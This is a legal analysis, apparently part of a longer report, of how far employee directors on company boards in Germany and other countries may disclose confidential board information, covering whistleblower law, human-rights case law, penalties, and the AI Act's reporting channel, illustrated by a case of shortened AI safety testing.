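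Section 36 prohibits reprisals, including threats and attempts. If the director suffers a disadvantage at work and claims that it was a response to the report, the law presumes that it was. The company then has to prove that it had good reasons for the measure or that the measure was unrelated to the report. For example, a company that passes over an employee director for promotion two months after a report to BaFin will need better evidence than a manager's recollection that another candidate seemed better. Under section 39, agreements that restrict a whistleblower's rights are ineffective.

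It is less certain how the act protects the board seat. A court can remove a supervisory board member for serious cause. If the only alleged cause is a protected report, removal should fail, because under section 35 the report did not breach secrecy. The company might argue instead that the director destroyed the trust between board members by acting secretly, as in the Frankfurt case. A court should be sceptical of this argument, since any external report made without warning could damage trust, and the act would give board members little protection if that justified removal. The argument is stronger if the director also deceived colleagues, for example by assuring them that nobody had contacted an authority.

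This reading is based on the wording of the Directive and the act rather than on established case law about board members. In February 2024, Gerdemann and Johnson wrote that there was still little literature on the act and hardly any settled case law. A director relying on the act should therefore get legal advice before sending the report, particularly if both their board seat and their job are at risk.

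### When an AI developer breaks the AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, a year after Germany passed its whistleblower act. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the Whistleblower Directive to reports of AI Act infringements. Before then, a person who reported such an infringement had to show that it also fell under another protected area, such as product safety or data protection.

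The list in the 2023 bill predates the AI Act and does not mention it. An explicit entry is the clearest way to bring German law into line, but three of the existing headings may already cover many infringements of the Act. These are rules on product safety and conformity, rules that protect life or health and whose breach carries a fine, and rules of the EU's internal market. The AI Act regulates AI systems partly as products, provides for fines and rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate the internal market. A director who reasonably believes that one of these headings applies is protected even if a court later disagrees.

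This changes the example of the shortened safety tests. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models ("models with systemic risk") to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. Developers must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. For models already on the market at that date, they have until August 2027 to comply. Managers who release a new model of this kind in the EU without any serious evaluation are probably breaking the law, and an employee director can report it.

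The answer is less clear if the managers cut the tests from three months to three weeks, because the AI Act does not set a minimum number of days. The director would need some reason, beyond a general feeling that more testing is better, to think that three weeks were too short for an adequate evaluation. A memo in which the head of testing says that the team could not check whether the model helps people make biological weapons would be good evidence. The act's wider definition of a violation might also help the director if the managers ran a token test just to say they had run one, since this would defeat the purpose of the rule.

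The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models and has accepted confidential reports through an online tool since November 2025. German law also protects people who report breaches of EU law to the competent EU bodies, so a director does not have to go through the Federal Office of Justice. The Commission can fine a developer that gives it misleading information in reply to a formal request. If the managers told the AI Office that the tests had lasted three months, the director could report that as well.

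Some dangerous decisions will remain lawful. The managers might give a small group inside the company unusual control over a powerful model, or weaken an internal safety policy that goes beyond what the AI Act requires. A director who objects to such a decision has to look for protection outside the whistleblower act.

### The human rights test

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, including that of people who reveal wrongdoing at work. German courts take the Convention into account when they interpret national law. The best-known German case is Heinisch, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2011.

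Brigitte Heinisch was a geriatric nurse in a Berlin nursing home run by a company mostly owned by the state of Berlin. She and her colleagues repeatedly told management that there were too few staff to care for the residents properly. An inspection by the health insurers' medical service had also found serious shortcomings. In December 2004, after a warning letter from her lawyer had brought no improvement, she filed a criminal complaint accusing the company of fraud for charging for care it did not provide. Prosecutors dropped the case, and the company dismissed her without notice in February 2005. She won in the Berlin labour court but lost on appeal.

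The Strasbourg judges found that Germany had violated her freedom of expression by upholding the dismissal. They considered the public interest in the information, its accuracy, the harm to the employer, her motives, whether she had another effective way to raise the problem, and the severity of the penalty. They concluded that the public's interest in the care of vulnerable old people outweighed the company's interest in its reputation. The Deutscher Bundestag notes in its account of the ruling that the judges also confirmed that employees owe their employer loyalty, restraint and confidentiality, and that going public is a last resort.

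Heinisch had alleged a crime. The Grand Chamber, the court's highest formation, went further in Halet v. Luxembourg in February 2023. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC and gave a journalist 16 documents, mostly tax returns of multinational companies. The documents added to earlier leaks about how Luxembourg helped such companies pay very little tax. The arrangements were not illegal. A Luxembourg court convicted Halet and fined him €1,000 after deciding that his documents added too little new information to justify the harm to PwC.

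The Grand Chamber held by twelve votes to five that the conviction violated Article 10. It accepted that disclosing information can be in the public interest when it reveals lawful but reprehensible conduct, or even when it contributes to a serious debate about whether some practice harms the public. It added that the public interest generally carries less weight in such cases than when the information reveals a crime. In Halet's case, the court found that the importance of the debate about corporate tax avoidance outweighed both his duty of professional secrecy and the harm he had caused his employer.

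Halet's case is more useful to a director at an AI developer who wants to reveal a dangerous but lawful decision. The public has an obvious interest in whether a company releases a powerful model after only three weeks of tests. If the board has refused to act and no authority has the power to intervene, the director can also argue that going public was the only way left to raise the alarm. A short, accurate statement that the company cut its tests would be easier to defend than publishing the whole board paper, which might contain technical details that help competitors or criminals.

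The company would have serious arguments too. Neither Heinisch nor Halet sat on a board, and a director has more influence over the decision and a stronger duty to keep the board's discussions secret. A court might also conclude that the public could have had the same debate without the leak, perhaps because independent experts were already testing the model. If the danger was grave and the evidence good, the director would have a reasonable chance of having the disclosure found lawful, but no certainty.

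A director should also check the facts carefully. In Gawlik v. Liechtenstein (2021), a deputy chief physician told prosecutors he suspected a colleague of killing patients with morphine. He had looked only at the electronic records, although the paper files would have shown him that the suspicion was unfounded. The hospital dismissed him, and the European Court of Human Rights found that the dismissal did not violate Article 10, even though he had not acted from improper motives. Board members can demand a report from the managers at any time, so a court may well expect them to check more than an ordinary employee could.

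Relief under the Convention is also slow. Heinisch won in Strasbourg more than six years after her dismissal. The balancing test helps a director who is already in court, but a director deciding whether to disclose can be much less sure of protection than under a list of protected violations.

### Resigning

A supervisory board member can normally resign without giving a reason, although the company's articles often set a notice period. Resigning appeals to a director who no longer wants to share responsibility for what the board is doing, but the duty of secrecy continues afterwards. Köstler points out that former members must still judge for themselves what is secret.

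Directors who resign before raising the alarm have less information to rely on. A former director cannot demand reports, call a meeting or vote, and may have had to return the board papers. The employee side may also lose a vote until a substitute member or a newly appointed director takes the seat. If the board is split ten to ten on whether to investigate the chief executive, an employee director who resigns in protest may help the chief executive. Resigning also does not remove liability for an earlier breach of the duty of care, so a director who knew about a fraud for a year and left without telling anyone is still liable for that year.

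A director who resigns can say so once the company has been told. At a listed company, an unexpected resignation may be inside information, so the director should not tell friends or the union before the company has had a chance to decide whether it must announce the resignation. The director may thank the workforce, describe work that is no longer secret and repeat opinions already public.

Giving the reason for a resignation is the difficult part. "I could not support the board's handling of the chief executive's expenses" reveals the subject of a confidential discussion. "I no longer had confidence in the board's supervision of the managers" reveals no particular fact, though journalists will certainly ask questions. The second statement is probably lawful if the director has criticised the board's supervision before, and riskier if everyone knows that the board has recently discussed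 only one controversial matter.

If the company falsely announces that a director left "for personal reasons", the duty of loyalty does not require the director to confirm it. The director can ask the company to correct the statement and, if it refuses, can probably say that the reasons were not personal, without explaining what they were.

A director who wants to explain more should consider a protected report instead. The act covers violations at an organisation where the person reporting used to work, so a former director can still report false expense claims to the Federal Office of Justice and, if the authority does not act in time, make them public under section 32. It is usually better to report before resigning, while the director can still read the managers' answers and ask follow-up questions.

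## What a breach costs and how far the risk silences people

Suppose an employee director gives a journalist the receipts behind the chief executive's false expense claims, without meeting the conditions for a protected report. The company can claim damages, ask a court to forbid further disclosures, apply for a prosecution and try to have the director removed from the board. If the director also works for the company, it can try to dismiss them. The management board acts for the company in all of these except removal from the board, which is up to the supervisory board and a court. So the chief executive's closest colleagues would make most of the decisions about punishing the director.

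### The penalties and who can start them

The last column of the table gives the cases against employee directors that Köstler knew of when he revised his guide in September 2010.

| Penalty | Who starts it | What the company must show | Known cases in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction | The company | A first or repeated breach is likely; no fault or loss needed | One claim |
| Damages | The company | A possible breach and a financial loss it caused; the director must then prove due care | None |
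| Prosecution | The public prosecutor, if the management board applies | Deliberate disclosure of a company secret without authority | None |
| Removal from the board | The supervisory board, by simple majority, applies to the local court | Serious cause | Three |
| Dismissal from the job | The employer | A serious breach of the employment contract | At least two upheld, one rejected |

An injunction is the mildest of these, because it only orders the director to stop. The company also has to seek one quickly, because once a newspaper has printed the receipts they are no longer secret, and a court may find nothing left to protect.

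A director is liable for damages only if the breach causes a financial loss and the director is at fault. Carelessness is enough to establish fault, and Köstler gives the examples of giving little thought to the duty or taking no expert advice. If the two sides dispute whether the director took proper care, the Stock Corporation Act puts the burden of proof on the director. A lawyer's written opinion obtained before the disclosure is therefore useful evidence, even if a court later disagrees with it.

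The company will probably find it hardest to prove its loss. If a leaked merger plan pushes up the price of the other company by €50 million, the sum is at least easy to state. But if a customer reads about the receipts and cancels a contract, the director can argue that the customer left because of the fraud, and the company will reply that the customer would have stayed if the fraud had not been published. Köstler knew of no judgment that would help settle this dispute.

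The Act sets no upper limit on damages, so a single award could ruin someone on an ordinary salary. Köstler gave the period of liability as five years, but parliament extended it to ten for listed companies at the end of 2010.

Section 404 of Germany's Stock Corporation Act (*Aktiengesetz*, AktG) currently sets a maximum sentence of one year in prison for disclosing a company secret, or two years if the company is listed. The maximum rises to two years, or three for a listed company, if the person acts for payment or intends to enrich themselves or someone else or to harm someone. A court can impose a fine instead. The higher maximum for intent to harm should worry a director who openly wants the chief executive removed, because a prosecutor could argue that the leak was meant to harm the chief executive.

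Prosecutors can act against a supervisory board member only if the management board applies for prosecution. *§ 85 Breach of confidentiality*, the parallel provision for private limited companies, gives the same power to their managing directors. Executives under suspicion may hesitate to use it, since they would be inviting a prosecutor to examine the evidence against them.

Managers would have less reason to hesitate before applying for a prosecution if the disclosed decision was lawful. If a director at a listed AI developer told a newspaper that the managers had cut a model's safety tests to three weeks, and no law required longer tests, the director could not argue that the plan was evidence of an offence, and the managers could apply for a prosecution without risking one themselves.

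Removal under section 103 is the penalty most specific to board members. On a board of twenty, the shareholders' directors can use the chair's casting vote to pass an application to remove an employee director, even if all ten employee directors oppose it. If the accused director may not vote, the shareholders' directors win ten to nine without the casting vote.

The court then has to find serious cause. Köstler reads that phrase strictly, citing the drafters of the 1965 Act, who described a member whose conduct was so grossly against the company's interests that the company could no longer tolerate them. If a modest breach were enough, the majority could use the courts to remove its most awkward opponents.

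### Why a works council member is safer

Section 26 of the Codetermination Act forbids the company from disadvantaging employee directors because of their office. It protects a director whom managers want to dismiss for asking unwelcome questions at board meetings. It helps much less after a leak, because managers will say they are punishing the breach and would do the same to anyone who leaked. Section 26 also lacks the presumption of reprisal that follows a protected report.

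Works council members have much stronger protection. As a rule, the employer cannot dismiss them with notice during their term or for a year afterwards. To dismiss them without notice, the employer needs serious cause and, under section 103 of the Works Constitution Act, the works council's consent. If the council refuses, the employer must get a labour court to override the refusal before dismissing the member.

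As Köstler points out, the codetermination statutes do not expressly give employee directors the special protection that works council members have. Parliament attached it to the works council and a few related offices, so a director has it only by also holding one of those. A plausible reason is that a works council constantly argues with the employer about shifts, overtime and dismissals, while a supervisory board member is part of the company's own system of control and meets the managers a few times a year. But this reason does not cover a director who has to investigate the person running the company.

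Most employee directors who work for the company are chair or vice-chair of its works council, so in practice they have the extra protection. An ordinary employee who sits only on the supervisory board must rely on section 26 and the general law against unfair dismissal. The executive employee on the board is in a weaker position because executive employees cannot belong to a works council.

The stronger protection also has limits. The man who told his works council about a takeover was a member of that council, but he still kept his job only after a long court case.

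Labour courts upheld dismissals in two other cases that Köstler describes. One director had tried to profit by telling an estate agent friend which land the company wanted to buy. The other had passed on confidential documents to vilify the chair of the management board.

Köstler treats both cases as untypical. The land deal clearly was, since it was plain self-enrichment. The second case is harder to dismiss, because almost any chief executive whose expense claims appeared in a newspaper would complain of vilification. A director who had passed on proof of fraud would have a far better defence than one who had passed on gossip, but would still have to argue it in court while out of work or under threat of dismissal.

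### How often companies use these powers

Three attempts at removal are very few for the 44 years from the Stock Corporation Act taking effect to Köstler's guide. In 2016, the companies where employees held half the seats had at least 3,800 employee directors in total. Even if Köstler missed most of the cases, any one director was very unlikely to face a removal attempt in a given year.

Later evidence is thinner and comes mainly from a related body, the European works council, which represents a multinational company's staff across several countries and whose members also have duties of secrecy. In *Confidentiality of information and worker participation*, a European Trade Union Institute handbook, Parker (2024) reports no known court case against a council member. Courts have, however, ruled on managers who misused confidentiality, including during redundancies.

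Parker cites research by Laulom and Dorssemont, who found that many countries punish employee representatives for breaking secrecy but have few rules on companies that abuse it. For example, a manager who marks a harmless document "confidential" may face no penalty.

Few cases would arise if the threat frightened directors into silence, so the short list of cases does not show that the threat has no effect. Companies may also be unable to find out who talked, or they may know and prefer not to sue because a trial would publicize the leaked information again. Some directors probably give way after a warning letter, and those disputes do not appear in the law reports.

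Köstler advises directors not to underestimate the risk. This is sensible for an individual, because a remote chance of losing a career can outweigh a large public benefit that goes to others.

### What directors tell other employee representatives

The largest survey of employee directors in Europe suggests that most of them talk about their board work. In *Praxis der Mitbestimmung in Europa*, Conchon and Waddington (2015) analysed 4,155 replies from sixteen countries and from companies with the European legal form. They found that 85% of respondents informed unions, works councils or employees about matters before the board, though some did so much more often than others.

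That figure shows that employee directors do not generally stay silent, but it does not distinguish between a director who tells the works council that the board discussed training and one who hands over a secret plan to close a factory. The survey also has no specific results for Germany on this point, and Nordic directors made up nearly half of the respondents to some questions.

The survey's age and response rate also matter. The questionnaires went out between 2009 and 2012, and 24.9% were returned, according to an earlier briefing by the same two researchers, the University of Manchester's *The UK policy challenges implicit in board-level employee representation* (2014). Directors who answer a long questionnaire may well be more active and more willing to report back than those who don't.

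Waddington and Conchon returned to confidentiality in a 2016 book. According to *Careless whispers* (Franca and Doherty, 2020), the book found that companies in various European countries were increasingly labelling almost everything at board level as confidential. One main reason was managers' fear that board members, particularly worker representatives, would pass information to outsiders such as journalists.

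Franca and Doherty studied this more closely in Slovenia, where they visited twelve large public companies, nearly all partly state-owned, in the autumn of 2017. At each, they interviewed a chief executive or other board member who did not represent employees, an employee director, and a works council member who did not sit on the board. The 36 interviews make it possible to compare how the three groups saw the same practice, but they are too few to give reliable percentages for Europe.

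Senior managers labelled all board material confidential at eight of the companies and most of it at three. Only one company used the label selectively. Four of the twelve chief executives and board members said it was safer to label everything. Five employee directors thought the documents' authors were mainly protecting themselves, and three blamed the lack of a clear legal definition. All three groups agreed that companies sometimes abused the label.

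The labelling made it harder for employee directors to work with the people they represented. More than half of these directors, and half of the works council members, said it strongly affected relations between them. Almost half of the employee directors never consulted the works council before a board meeting. Works council members often expected a full report afterwards, and only three mentioned the director's duty of confidentiality.

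Some directors shared information labelled confidential with the works council. At certain companies, managers tacitly let them pass on particular information. Other directors decided for themselves what to share, sometimes under pressure from the council. One director said that if managers labelled everything concerning workers as confidential, the directors would "find a way" to get it to the council.

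Franca and Doherty regard the unspoken understandings as breaches that managers tolerate. In Germany some of them might be lawful, because the management board can tacitly release a fact from secrecy. But a director who wants to expose misconduct cannot count on tacit permission. Managers may be happy to let a director tell the works council about a reorganisation, and they can withdraw their permission if the director goes too far. They are unlikely to let a director reveal the chief executive's false expense claims.

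The chief executives and board members all wanted zero tolerance for disclosures to outsiders. Employee directors and works council members knew they should keep secrets but were more willing to consider going to the media, especially if managers might be acting unlawfully. This suggests that people feel less bound by the duty when a law may have been broken. But saying this in an interview is much easier than going to the media, and the study did not count directors who had discovered wrongdoing and stayed silent.

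Slovenian law also leaves companies freer than German law to decide what is confidential. Under Germany's objective test, stamping every page confidential should count for little, because a director can't tell from the stamps which pages the managers have thought about. In practice, a cautious director may obey the stamp anyway, while a less cautious one may stop taking any stamp seriously and leak something that matters.

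*What is said in European Works Councils stays there* (2019), a set of case studies, found that councils that actively challenged management could reduce the amount of information labelled confidential and could then speak more freely to staff. An employee director could do the same by asking managers at each meeting which pages are secret, why, and until when. The minutes would record the answers in case the company later sued.

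### Do leaks make managers withhold information?

Defenders of strict secrecy worry instead that leaks weaken the whole board's supervision of managers. The company-law scholars Paul Davies and Klaus Hopt observed in 2013 that confidential information gets out even in countries with well-established rules on boardroom secrecy, such as Germany (cited in Franca and Doherty). Managers who expect leaks may give the supervisory board less information, give it later, or settle important questions before the meeting. On this view, even a director who leaks to expose an abuse makes it harder for every board to discover later ones.

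Fear of leaks can make a company behave badly. In 2005 and 2006, after the press reported confidential board matters, Deutsche Telekom's security department had phone records searched for contacts between journalists and supervisory board members. The records contained phone numbers and call times but not the conversations. One target was an employee director who led the group's works council.

The magazine *Der Spiegel* broke the story in May 2008, after the company, under a new chief executive, had gone to the prosecutors. In November 2010 a court in Bonn sentenced a former department head in corporate security to three and a half years in prison for breaching telecommunications secrecy, among other offences. Prosecutors also investigated the former chief executive and the former chair of the supervisory board, but dropped both cases for lack of evidence.

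The prison sentence thus went to a man who had searched for the leak. Yet the search may have done more to silence employee directors than section 404 has, because it gave them reason to fear that even a lawful call to a journalist would look suspicious. Few companies hold their directors' private phone records, but most hold their employees' work email, and an AI developer would have unusually good tools for searching it.

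Deutsche Telekom's reaction is evidence that managers take leaks seriously, but not that employee directors cause most of them. Half of the Slovenian chief executives and board members recalled leaks of sensitive information to the media, and they generally attributed these to shareholders' representatives. This is notable because people on the shareholders' side had little reason to protect the employee directors' reputation. But the finding rests on the memories of a handful of people, and the source of a leak is rarely clear.

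Evidence from other settings is mixed but fairly reassuring. *How to deal with confidential information* (2021), a guide for European works councils, cites a 2016 survey in which 15% of managers said that giving information to their council had led to breaches. In another study that year, by the employers' federation BusinessEurope, managers were concerned about confidentiality but did not consider it a particularly serious problem. British companies gave similar fears as a reason for not appointing worker directors. According to Personnel Today's *FTSE 350 companies could do better on employee voice*, the researcher Briône found that companies with such directors had coped well. Most of those companies had chosen to appoint them, though, so they may already have had better relations with their staff.

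It is harder to establish whether managers respond by withholding information. Parker reports a survey in which nearly four in ten members of European works councils said management often refused to give them information, citing confidentiality. About a third said management did not often impose confidentiality. German managers are less able to refuse a supervisory board, which can demand reports from them by law.

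Outside the French-speaking countries, the directors in Conchon and Waddington's survey were satisfied with the quality and timing of the information they received. This is evidence against the idea that managers routinely withhold information from employee directors. But directors can judge only the papers they see, and they may be satisfied with a report that omits a fact they needed.

More worryingly, 30% of directors in the same survey said the board's most important decisions were really made in preparatory meetings without employee representatives. In Germany and Austria, 23% said this, and only 32% said the decisions were made in the board meeting itself. Of the directors who thought decisions were made without them, 67% felt they were merely informed or consulted, compared with 45% of all respondents.

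Conchon and Waddington interpret these meetings as a way of limiting employees' power, though defenders of secrecy could see them as a precaution against leaks. The survey did not establish why the others met separately, and they may have had both motives. The shareholders' side would have reason to agree its position in advance even if no employee director had ever leaked anything.

Harsher penalties would therefore be a doubtful remedy. They would do nothing about private meetings held for tactical reasons, and companies hardly use the penalties they already have. Marking less information as confidential might help both sides more, because managers could defend the label more easily in court and directors would know which secrets they had to keep. It would not stop private meetings either, so colleagues could still settle a matter such as the chief executive's expenses beforehand and leave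 it off the agenda.

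## How other countries answer the same questions

Employees in the Nordic countries can get board seats at much smaller companies than employees in Germany, where a company needs more than 500 employees, compared with 25 in Sweden. In all six countries in the table, employee directors owe the company the same basic duties as the other directors.

| Country | Who gets a seat, and when | Secrecy | Whom they may consult | Matters closed to them |
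|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Two seats from 25 employees, three from 1,000 in companies with several lines of business; unions appoint | Part of the duty of loyalty | In practice, their union's board | Collective agreements, strikes and similar conflicts |
| Denmark | From 35 employees, half as many seats as the other directors and at least two; staff elect | No unauthorised disclosure | The union's chair, on matters important to staff | Personal conflicts of interest |
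| Norway | One seat above 30 employees, up to a third above 50; staff elect | Part of the duty of loyalty | No express rule | Personal conflicts of interest |
| France | One or two seats from 1,000 employees in France or 5,000 worldwide; staff elect, or unions or works committees appoint | Discretion about what the chair declares confidential | No express exception for unions or works committees | No special list |
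| Austria | About a third of the supervisory board; the works council sends its own members | Same as for shareholders' directors | Scholars disagree about the works council | Committees on the company's relations with its managers |
| China | At least one seat from 300 employees, unless staff sit on a supervisory board; staff elect | No unauthorised disclosure of company secrets | No express rule | No special list |

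### One board instead of two

Nordic employee directors usually sit on a company's only board, which sets its strategy and appoints its chief executive. The *Norwegian Public Limited Liability Companies Act* (1997) bars the chief executive from sitting on the board.

An employee director at a Norwegian AI developer could therefore ask the board to decide how long the safety tests on a new model should last. A German supervisory board would first have to make the release subject to its consent. But the Norwegian director would share responsibility for the decision, so criticising it afterwards would be awkward.

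Danish managers have the right to attend and speak at board meetings unless the board decides otherwise in the particular case, according to the Danish Business Authority's *Consolidating Act public private limited liability companies* (2021), a translation of the Danish statute. A director with proof that the chief executive had made false expense claims would need a majority to exclude the chief executive from the meeting, and the request would alert the chief executive. A director who loses the vote can have a dissenting opinion entered in the minutes.

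Nordic employee directors also have a smaller share of the votes than German ones. The *Danish Act on Public and Private Limited Companies* (2015) gives staff half as many seats as the other directors have. If the shareholders elect six directors, the staff elect three, who need two more votes to reach a majority of five. On a German board of twenty, the ten employee directors need only one more vote.

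The low thresholds also make the seats look more common than they are, because employees usually have to ask for them. In Denmark, the *Companies Act 2009 and Implementation Edict 2012* (2024) requires at least half of all employees to vote in favour, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. In Norwegian companies with up to 200 employees, a majority of the employees must demand the seats. *Ansattes styrerepresentasjon i privat sektor* (Hagen and Svarstad, 2021) notes that earlier surveys had found employee representatives on fewer and fewer Norwegian boards.

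Larger Norwegian companies may also have a corporate assembly, which elects and oversees the board. Employees choose a third of its members. Any member can demand the information they consider necessary at its meetings, and the assembly can investigate the company directly or through a committee. This gives staff a second way to question the managers, although many companies agree with their employees to have an extra employee seat on the board instead of an assembly.

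### Sweden lets directors talk to the union's board

Sweden's *Board Representation (Private Sector Employees) Act* (1987) lets local unions that have a collective agreement with the company choose the employee directors, rather than having the whole workforce elect them. Without such an agreement, even a company with thousands of employees need not have any employee directors.

Parker reports that neither this Act nor the Swedish Companies Act expressly requires employee directors to keep information confidential. They must keep secrets because they owe the company loyalty. But the Act was partly meant to give unions insight into the business, which employee directors could hardly provide if they told the union nothing. In practice, they inform the union's board but not its ordinary members, and whoever receives the information must also keep it secret.

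This is close to what some German union lawyers want for works councils. But the practice has no clear basis in the statute, and lawyers disagree about its limits. The company's board can also order secrecy on a sensitive matter. A director who votes against the order must still obey it, but can ask the board for permission to tell the union.

The German director who told his works council about a takeover had to fight for his job in court. A Swedish employee director is less likely to lose their job for breaking board confidentiality. According to Parker, an employer cannot dismiss them for it, because dismissal could violate the right of association. The director may still owe damages if the disclosure causes the company a financial loss.

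German lawyers still argue about whether information about serious wrongdoing can be a trade secret, but the Swedish Trade Secrets Act excludes information about a criminal offence or other serious wrongdoing. A Swedish company therefore cannot call proof of its chief executive's fraud a trade secret. A director's duty of loyalty is wider than the Act, however, and can still forbid some disclosures.

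The Swedish whistleblower act covers board members, as the EU's Whistleblower Directive requires. It applies to breaches of EU law and to other wrongdoing that the public has an interest in knowing about. If managers cut short safety tests that no law requires, a director at an AI developer would therefore have a better argument under the Swedish act than under the German one, which lists the violations it covers. The director would still have to show that the decision was wrongdoing and not just bad judgment. The Swedish act also lets whistleblowers consult their union before they report, which the German act does not clearly provide for.

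### Which meetings a Swedish director must miss

Swedish employee directors may not take part when the board deals with collective agreements, industrial action, or other issues in which a union at the workplace has a material interest that may conflict with the company's. The German codetermination statutes contain no such list.

The exclusion helps employee directors who want to speak freely, because they never hear how the company plans to handle a strike and nobody can accuse them of leaking the plan. The exclusion also gives the shareholders' directors less reason to settle everything else in private.

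It can, however, keep employee directors out of board discussions about some kinds of misconduct. Suppose managers have been hiding overtime to avoid paying what the collective agreement requires. The employee directors must leave when the board discusses how to answer the union's claim, although they may know more about the overtime than anyone else there. This problem does not arise with the chief executive's false expense claims, and it should not arise with shortened safety tests unless the union is already in dispute with the company over them.

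If a company's work is scientific and non-profit, or has certain other protected aims, a further exclusion bars its employee directors from taking part in decisions about those aims. An AI developer run as a non-profit research company could therefore have employee directors who vote on its budget but not on its purpose. A commercial developer should not be able to rely on the exclusion simply because it employs scientists.

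Swedish law gives employee directors more access to the work done before a board meeting. When directors or officers appointed for the purpose prepare a matter for the board, one employee representative may attend and join the discussion. This partly addresses a problem Conchon and Waddington found in their survey, of decisions being made in advance without employee directors. But it covers only formal preparation, not private conversations between the chair and the chief executive.

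The deputies of employee directors may also attend and speak at board meetings, even when the directors are present. An employee director who sees something suspicious therefore often has several colleagues who heard the same discussion and can check the facts.

### Denmark's test for disclosure

Denmark's official *Guidance for electoral procedure* (2011) allows an employee director to disclose confidential information only if the director considers the disclosure objectively justified for performing the role and the disclosure does not harm the company's interests.

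The second condition is hard to meet when the information is about misconduct, because exposure usually harms the company at first. It is easier to argue that disclosure serves the company in the end when a director talks confidentially with a union leader than when the director gives a newspaper interview. The Danish Supreme Court's acquittal in Grøngaard and Bang concerned a confidential talk with a union leader.

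Danish employee directors have no specific obligation to look after the workforce's interests, according to the law firm Gorrissen Federspiel. They therefore cannot defend every disclosure by pointing to those interests. All Scandinavian directors must act in the company's interest, and people have disagreed about what this means for employee directors since the first ones took office in the early 1970s, according to *Employee Representatives on Company Boards* (2020).

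Denmark protects employee directors more than Germany does. Employee directors, and an equal number of their deputies, have the same protection against dismissal as union shop stewards. Only those who elected a director can vote that director out, so shareholders cannot vote out an employee director. The board must also inform staff about the company's affairs as often as necessary, unless the information is confidential. Directors can use this duty to press the board to make an announcement instead of taking the risk of making one themselves.

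Danish companies can also create employee seats that the law does not require. The managers and employees must agree on the scheme, and the shareholders must write it into the company's articles by a qualified majority. Directors elected this way have the usual duties and the same protection from dismissal as those in legally required employee seats. An AI developer with 20 employees could therefore set up a protected seat before it reached the 35-employee threshold. The scheme ends if the managers and employees no longer agree on it, so it offers weak protection against managers who turn hostile.

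### Austria's works council delegates

Austria has a two-board system, like Germany, but the works council sends its own members to the supervisory board. It can do so in any stock corporation that has a works council, and in private limited companies with more than 300 employees. The works council can recall these members, and they lose their board seats if they leave the works council.

Many Austrian lawyers think these delegates must keep secrets even from the works council that sent them. May's 2022 Viennese master's thesis, *Entbindung von der Verschwiegenheitspflicht im Aufsichtsrat*, contrasts several views. Cerny argued in 1968 that the delegates answer mainly to the works council, so their task of representing employees comes before company secrecy. Kalss accepts no exception to secrecy for them, and Kittel considers passing confidential information to the works council a serious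 breach for which they are personally liable.

Jabornegg takes a middle position, which May also favours. On this view, delegates must weigh the two duties in each case and may tell the works council what it needs to represent the employees. This is the most convincing reading of a law that requires delegates to come from the works council, but relying on it is risky. A delegate who weighs the duties wrongly may be liable, and a court will decide only afterwards whether they did.

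Austrian law restricts employee directors more than German law does in matters concerning managers. Employee directors have no right to sit on committees that handle the company's relations with members of the management board, and these are the committees most likely to see a chief executive's expenses. Dismissing a manager requires a majority of the shareholders' directors as well as a majority of the whole board. On a board with six shareholders' directors and three employee directors, the employee directors and two of the shareholders' directors would have five of the nine votes, but the dismissal would fail because it needs the support of four shareholders' directors.

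### The French duty of discretion

In France, the Commercial Code requires directors to exercise discretion about information that is confidential by nature and that the chair of the board has declared confidential. Both conditions must be met, so the chair cannot make a harmless fact secret by labelling it. A director who repeats what was said without having heard such a declaration does not breach this duty, though the general duty of loyalty still applies.

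The French rule is clearer for directors than German law, which has no comparable requirement of a declaration. Its weakness is that in many French companies the same person is both chair and chief executive. If that person is suspected of wrongdoing, they can still make the declaration that triggers directors' duty of confidentiality. The information must also be confidential by nature, but a director may not want to test that in court.

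French employee directors may not serve as union delegates or as members of the works committee, the elected body that represents the staff, and must resign from these posts when they join the board. This separates two roles that the same person often holds in Germany. It also leaves directors without a regular place among the other employee representatives, and the rules on discretion contain no exception for talking to them.

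However, in companies with at least 50 employees, the works committee normally sends two delegates to board meetings, or one if the board already has employee directors. They can speak but not vote, and they receive the same documents as the directors. A German works council has no right to send delegates to board meetings.

These delegates can put the works committee's requests to the board, which must by law give a reasoned answer. The committee could, for example, ask for an outside check of senior managers' expenses. The duty of discretion binds everyone who attends, so a delegate cannot simply repeat information declared confidential to the rest of the committee. But the employee director has someone else at the meeting who has read the papers and can raise the subject openly.

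### European Companies

A company can avoid some national rules by becoming a European Company, or SE (*Societas Europaea*). This form has existed since 2004 and lets companies choose between one board and two. Norway offers the same choice even though it is outside the EU, according to worker-participation.eu's *Form of transposition*.

The managers and a special body of employee representatives negotiate over board seats before the SE is formed. If they fail to agree, the fallback rules in the EU's 2001 directive on employee involvement broadly preserve the share of seats that employees had before, so employees who had no seats may not get any. A German AI developer that became an SE with 450 employees could grow to 5,000 without having to give them any board seats, unless a later change in its structure reopened the negotiations.

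Article 8 of the directive forbids the employees' negotiators, the members of the SE's works council and their experts from revealing information they received in confidence. The company may withhold information if, by objective criteria, sharing it would seriously harm the company. The representatives must be able to challenge both secrecy and withholding before a court or an authority. According to Parker, the Swedish law implementing these rules lets the company impose secrecy when its best interests require it. Recipients may still share the information with other members of the same body.

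Article 8 does not govern employee directors on an SE's board. Article 49 of the SE Regulation does, and it forbids all board members to reveal information if doing so might harm the company's interests, unless national company law requires or permits disclosure or disclosure "is in the public interest".

The German Stock Corporation Act contains no such words. The exception could help an employee director who wants to reveal a lawful but dangerous decision, such as releasing a powerful AI model after three weeks of tests. A court might read it narrowly, perhaps as covering only reports to an authority, because a wide reading would remove most of the duty. Still, a director of an SE can cite the exception, whereas a director of an ordinary German company has to argue that disclosure serves the company.

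### China's rule since July 2024

China's revised Company Law, which took effect on 1 July 2024, requires a company with 300 or more employees to have at least one employee representative on its board of directors, unless it has a supervisory board that includes employee representatives. The staff choose the representative through an employee congress, a general staff meeting or another democratic procedure.

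The exception used to cover many companies, because employees had to make up at least a third of a Chinese supervisory board. The new law allows companies to replace that board with an audit committee of directors, and the securities regulator required listed companies to do so by 1 January 2026. So a listed company with 300 employees now needs an employee director.

The change gives the employee representative a vote on the board. Chinese supervisors could inspect the accounts and question the directors, but they could not vote. An employee director may also join the audit committee, which is well placed to examine a chief executive's expenses. The number of employee representatives may fall, though, because the law requires only one employee director.

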